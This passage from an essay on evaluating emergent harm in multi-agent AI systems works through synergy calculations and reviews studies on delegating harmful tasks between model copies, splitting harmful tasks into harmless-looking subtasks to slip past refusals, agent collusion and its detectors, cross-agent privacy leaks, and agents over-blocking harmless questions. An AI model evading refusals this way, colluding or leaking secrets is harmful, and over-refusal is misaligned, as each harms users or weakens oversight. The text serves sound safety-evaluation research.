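| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation greatly increases harm for most of the models. However, they count a task as completed if the second copy carries out its instructions in full, even if the first copy has removed the harmful part. With GPT-5, the harmful intent survived only once, so most of the 18 completed tasks may have been harmless. Ying and colleagues believe instead that the first copy often removed only part of the harm.

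The increases for Qwen and DeepSeek are too large for this to explain entirely. But the paired tests also put the first copy under pressure, for example with a deadline. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's second copy completed 23 tasks, but the harmful intent remained in only 14 of them, one fewer than the 15 that DeepSeek had completed alone. Pressure could therefore explain much of DeepSeek's increase. Ying and colleagues didn't repeat this test with Qwen.

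Claude was safer in a pair than alone because its first copy refused 35 of the requests outright. Delegation can therefore add a second check, though it can also introduce another way to fail.

Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks when given the whole task, but only 6–17% when given it as harmless-looking subtasks in separate sessions. In another experiment, a combination of models produced insecure code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models alone.

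### Matching indices in bits

None of these experiments calculated synergy, but the construction by Franco and Gershenson is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose each side draws its index at random from k equally likely values. Harm occurs with probability 1/k. For someone who knows only i, the probability that j matches it is still 1/k, so i gives 0 bits about harm, and so does j. Together they determine whether harm occurs:

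I(i, j; harm) = (1/k) log₂ k + (1 − 1/k) log₂ [k/(k − 1)].

As with the exclusive-or gate, the whole amount is synergy under any definition with non-negative atoms.

| Number of indices (k) | Harm occurs in | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 run in 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 run in 10 | 0.469 |
| 100 | 1 run in 100 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 1 run in 1,000 | 0.011 |

With two indices, this is the exclusive-or gate with its output reversed. As k grows, the synergy in bits shrinks, but knowing one agent's index still doesn't help predict harm.

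### A rare conjunction

Real harm is more likely to resemble an AND gate, where each condition alone gives some warning. Suppose harm requires two independent conditions, each of which holds in 1% of runs. For example, one agent may temporarily have permission to delete files while another misreads an instruction. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the two conditions together give

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = H(Y) = 0.001473 bits.

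As in the earlier AND gate, uncertainty remains only when the first condition holds. Here that means 0.0808 bits in 1% of runs, or 0.000808 bits on average, so

I(X₁; Y) = 0.001473 − 0.000808 = 0.000665 bits.

The second condition gives the same amount, so the synergy under MMI is 0.001473 − 0.000665 = 0.000808 bits. I_min and BROJA give the same value because both conditions have the same relation to harm. With fair inputs, the AND gate has 0.5 bits of synergy, about 600 times as much.

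| Probability of each condition | Harm occurs in | Total (bits) | MMI synergy (bits) | Synergistic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 run in 4 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 1 run in 100 | 0.081 | 0.047 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 1 run in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 1 run in 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 0.000011 | 53% |

The share stays near 55% while the frequency of harm falls by orders of magnitude, so an evaluator can't use the share to tell a common danger from a rare one. The number of bits falls with the frequency, but an evaluator who set the noise threshold above 0.0008 bits would miss this harm.

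Neither number depends on how severe the harm is. The expected cost per run is $100 if the harm costs $1 million each time, and a hundredth of a cent if it costs $1. The synergy is 0.0008 bits in both cases, because information depends only on probabilities.

Franco and Gershenson discuss simpler measures that at least have a direct meaning, such as the probability that a typical input leads to a dangerous action within a given number of steps. They warn that this probability is useless against an attacker, who would deliberately choose a rare input that does. Synergy in bits has the same weakness, because an attacker who can bring about both conditions can cause the harm every time, however rarely the conditions coincide by accident.

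### The dilemma over the target

In 10,000 ordinary runs, there is a 37% chance that this harm never occurs. The target is then constant, so every atom is exactly zero. If the harm does occur, the evaluator knows the system is unsafe before calculating anything.

Synergy is therefore difficult to use as an early warning of harm. If harm is the target variable, an evaluator can estimate synergy only from tests of the whole system in which harm occurred, and by then she already knows that the system can cause harm. She could choose a more common target, such as whether the system completes its task, but synergy would then also appear in ordinary teamwork, as it may in Riedl's guessing game.

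In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which a questioner has to combine records from several agents because no single agent has the answer. Some of the answers are sensitive and others are harmless.

A simplified version has two patients, numbered 1 and 2, one of whom is ill. One agent knows John's number, and another knows the ill patient's number. John is ill exactly when the numbers match. If each agent's number is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the agents have 1 bit of synergy about John's health. If the second agent instead knows which patient ordered a vegetarian lunch, the agents have 1 bit of synergy about John's lunch, because the probabilities are the same. Since the synergy is equal in both cases, only someone who knows what the variables mean can tell which bit is private.

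The agents in the experiment had trouble with the same distinction. When Patil and colleagues told them to consider what the questioner might be trying to learn, the agents blocked 89–97% of the sensitive questions, but their success rate on harmless questions fell from 64–76% to 53–62%.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by including harm in their definition of emergent systemic risk. The risk must be invisible in tests of single models, arise from interaction, and make the system less safe, reliable or accountable. Synergy could help measure the first condition, but the evaluator has to establish the harm separately. Bisconti and colleagues propose a vocabulary and possible indicators but have not yet tested them in experiments.

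The dilemma is less severe when nobody can see the harm in a single run. Masked disparity, for example, is a pattern across many loan decisions, so finding it requires a calculation.

### Targets that come before the harm

Testing with private information is the best way around the dilemma. The evaluator chooses the secret, so she can use it as the target without waiting for anyone to misuse it. She can vary the secret, record what each agent says, and calculate how much their answers together reveal about it.

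This can reveal a danger that an attack test would miss. Patil and colleagues gave their attacker a correct plan for obtaining the secret and recorded separately whether it collected every piece and whether it reached the right conclusion. If an attacker collects every piece but combines them wrongly, the attack fails even though the answers contain the secret, and a better attacker could extract it. The mutual information between the answers and the secret limits how much any attacker can learn about the secret from the answers, apart from what the attacker already knows.

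The evaluator can detect this leak without a redundancy function by comparing I(all answers; secret) with the information that each answer alone gives about the secret. If each answer alone gives 0 bits and the total is positive, the secret leaks only through a combination of answers. In real conversations, estimating these quantities from text would be the hard part.

Other precursors are harder to use. An evaluator worried about agents conspiring might choose signs of collusion as the target, since collusion may come well before any damage. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) looks for such signs in the models' internal activity. Detectors trained on agents instructed to collude worked only partly on agents that began to collude without instructions. Synergy about such a detector's output could therefore miss uninstructed collusion, which matters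 most. If the detector does work, an evaluator can use its output directly, without measuring synergy.

### Finding the agents responsible

After a test of the whole system reveals harm, the evaluator still has to find out which agents caused it. PID might help, because she now has harmful runs to analyse.

Suppose a system has four agents, each active in half of the runs, independently of the others. Harm occurs if agents 1 and 2 are both active, or if agents 3 and 4 are both active. The table shows the synergy about harm under MMI, and BROJA gives the same values.

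| Pair | Can cause harm without the others | Synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.274 |
| 3 and 4 | Yes | 0.274 |
| 1 and 3 | No | 0.180 |

The other three pairs are like agents 1 and 3. Ranking the pairs by synergy puts the two dangerous ones at the top, so the method works as a guide. But agents 1 and 3 also have substantial synergy, even though they can't cause harm by themselves. The evaluator couldn't tell from the values alone what level of synergy separates dangerous pairs from harmless ones.

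Direct tests give a clearer result. If the evaluator can activate two agents at a time, she can find both dangerous pairs in six runs, provided the agents behave the same way each time. Ablation, which means disabling parts and running the system again, is less reliable if she disables only one agent at a time. When all four are active, removing agent 1 changes nothing because agents 3 and 4 still cause the harm. She would have to disable at least two agents to stop it.

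Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile, which helps an evaluator who has found a dangerous combination, because a harm that needs two agents stops if either is unavailable. Spera similarly defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of capabilities that becomes safe when any one of them is removed. The evaluator still has to remove at least one member from every such set, as the example of the four agents shows.

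### Choosing which combinations to test

A system of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An evaluator who can't test them all might use logs of ordinary work to calculate which groups have the most synergy about task completion, and test those first. This heuristic is reasonable if dangerous combinations tend to involve agents that already work closely together.

It fails completely on the matching indices. Every β stops when the indices don't match, so β₃ behaves the same way with α₁ as with α₂. No statistic calculated from those safe runs could show that β₃ is unsafe with α₃.

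Spera's method can flag a dangerous group of agents before anyone assembles or runs it. The evaluator lists what each agent can do and which combinations are forbidden, and a program checks whether a proposed group has all the capabilities in any minimal unsafe set. The method depends on the evaluator writing the rules correctly, and there may be a great many minimal unsafe sets. If a forbidden action has 20 requirements and two different capabilities can satisfy each one, there are over a million such sets.

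### Comparing runs directly

When an evaluator can recognise the harm in a single run, the most direct approach is to change one part of the suspected combination at a time and see whether the harm disappears, as she would for a harmful reply to a photo and a question. She can do this without estimating a probability distribution or choosing a redundancy function.

Researchers often leave out even simpler comparisons. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They distinguish harm that a single agent could cause just as easily, harm that interaction makes worse, and harm that appears only in combination. Of 21 evaluations that studied the first two kinds, only six compared the group with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack on a group succeeded, but not whether the group contributed to the harm. Yang and colleagues recommend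 removing the suspected connection between agents, and replaying runs with parts disabled to test what caused the harm.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, use paired runs to measure how far damage spreads. They built a financial system with seven specialist agents and ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with an attack on one or more agents or on the information they share. They then calculated

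Harm amplification = global harm / local harm,

where local harm is how much the attacked agents or information deviate from the normal run, and global harm is the deviation over the whole system. Attacks on a single agent had the strongest amplification, but attacks on shared information succeeded most often.

The ratio favors attacks on a single agent. If all seven agents deviate equally, it is 7 when one agent is under attack and only 7/3 when three are. Any deviation from the normal run also counts as "harm", even when a fraud-detection agent notices the attack and prevents damage by blocking a transfer. Rahman and colleagues also report attack success and a separate score for malicious impact, which better indicate how bad the outcome was.

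Paired runs are most useful when the evaluator can set the conditions herself. In the rare-conjunction example, she could cause the harm in one run by making both conditions hold, whereas ordinary testing would take 10,000 runs on average. But if she hasn't thought of one of the conditions, she can't set it in a test or include it as a source in a decomposition. Her best chance of finding the harm is then to run the whole system many times under varied conditions.
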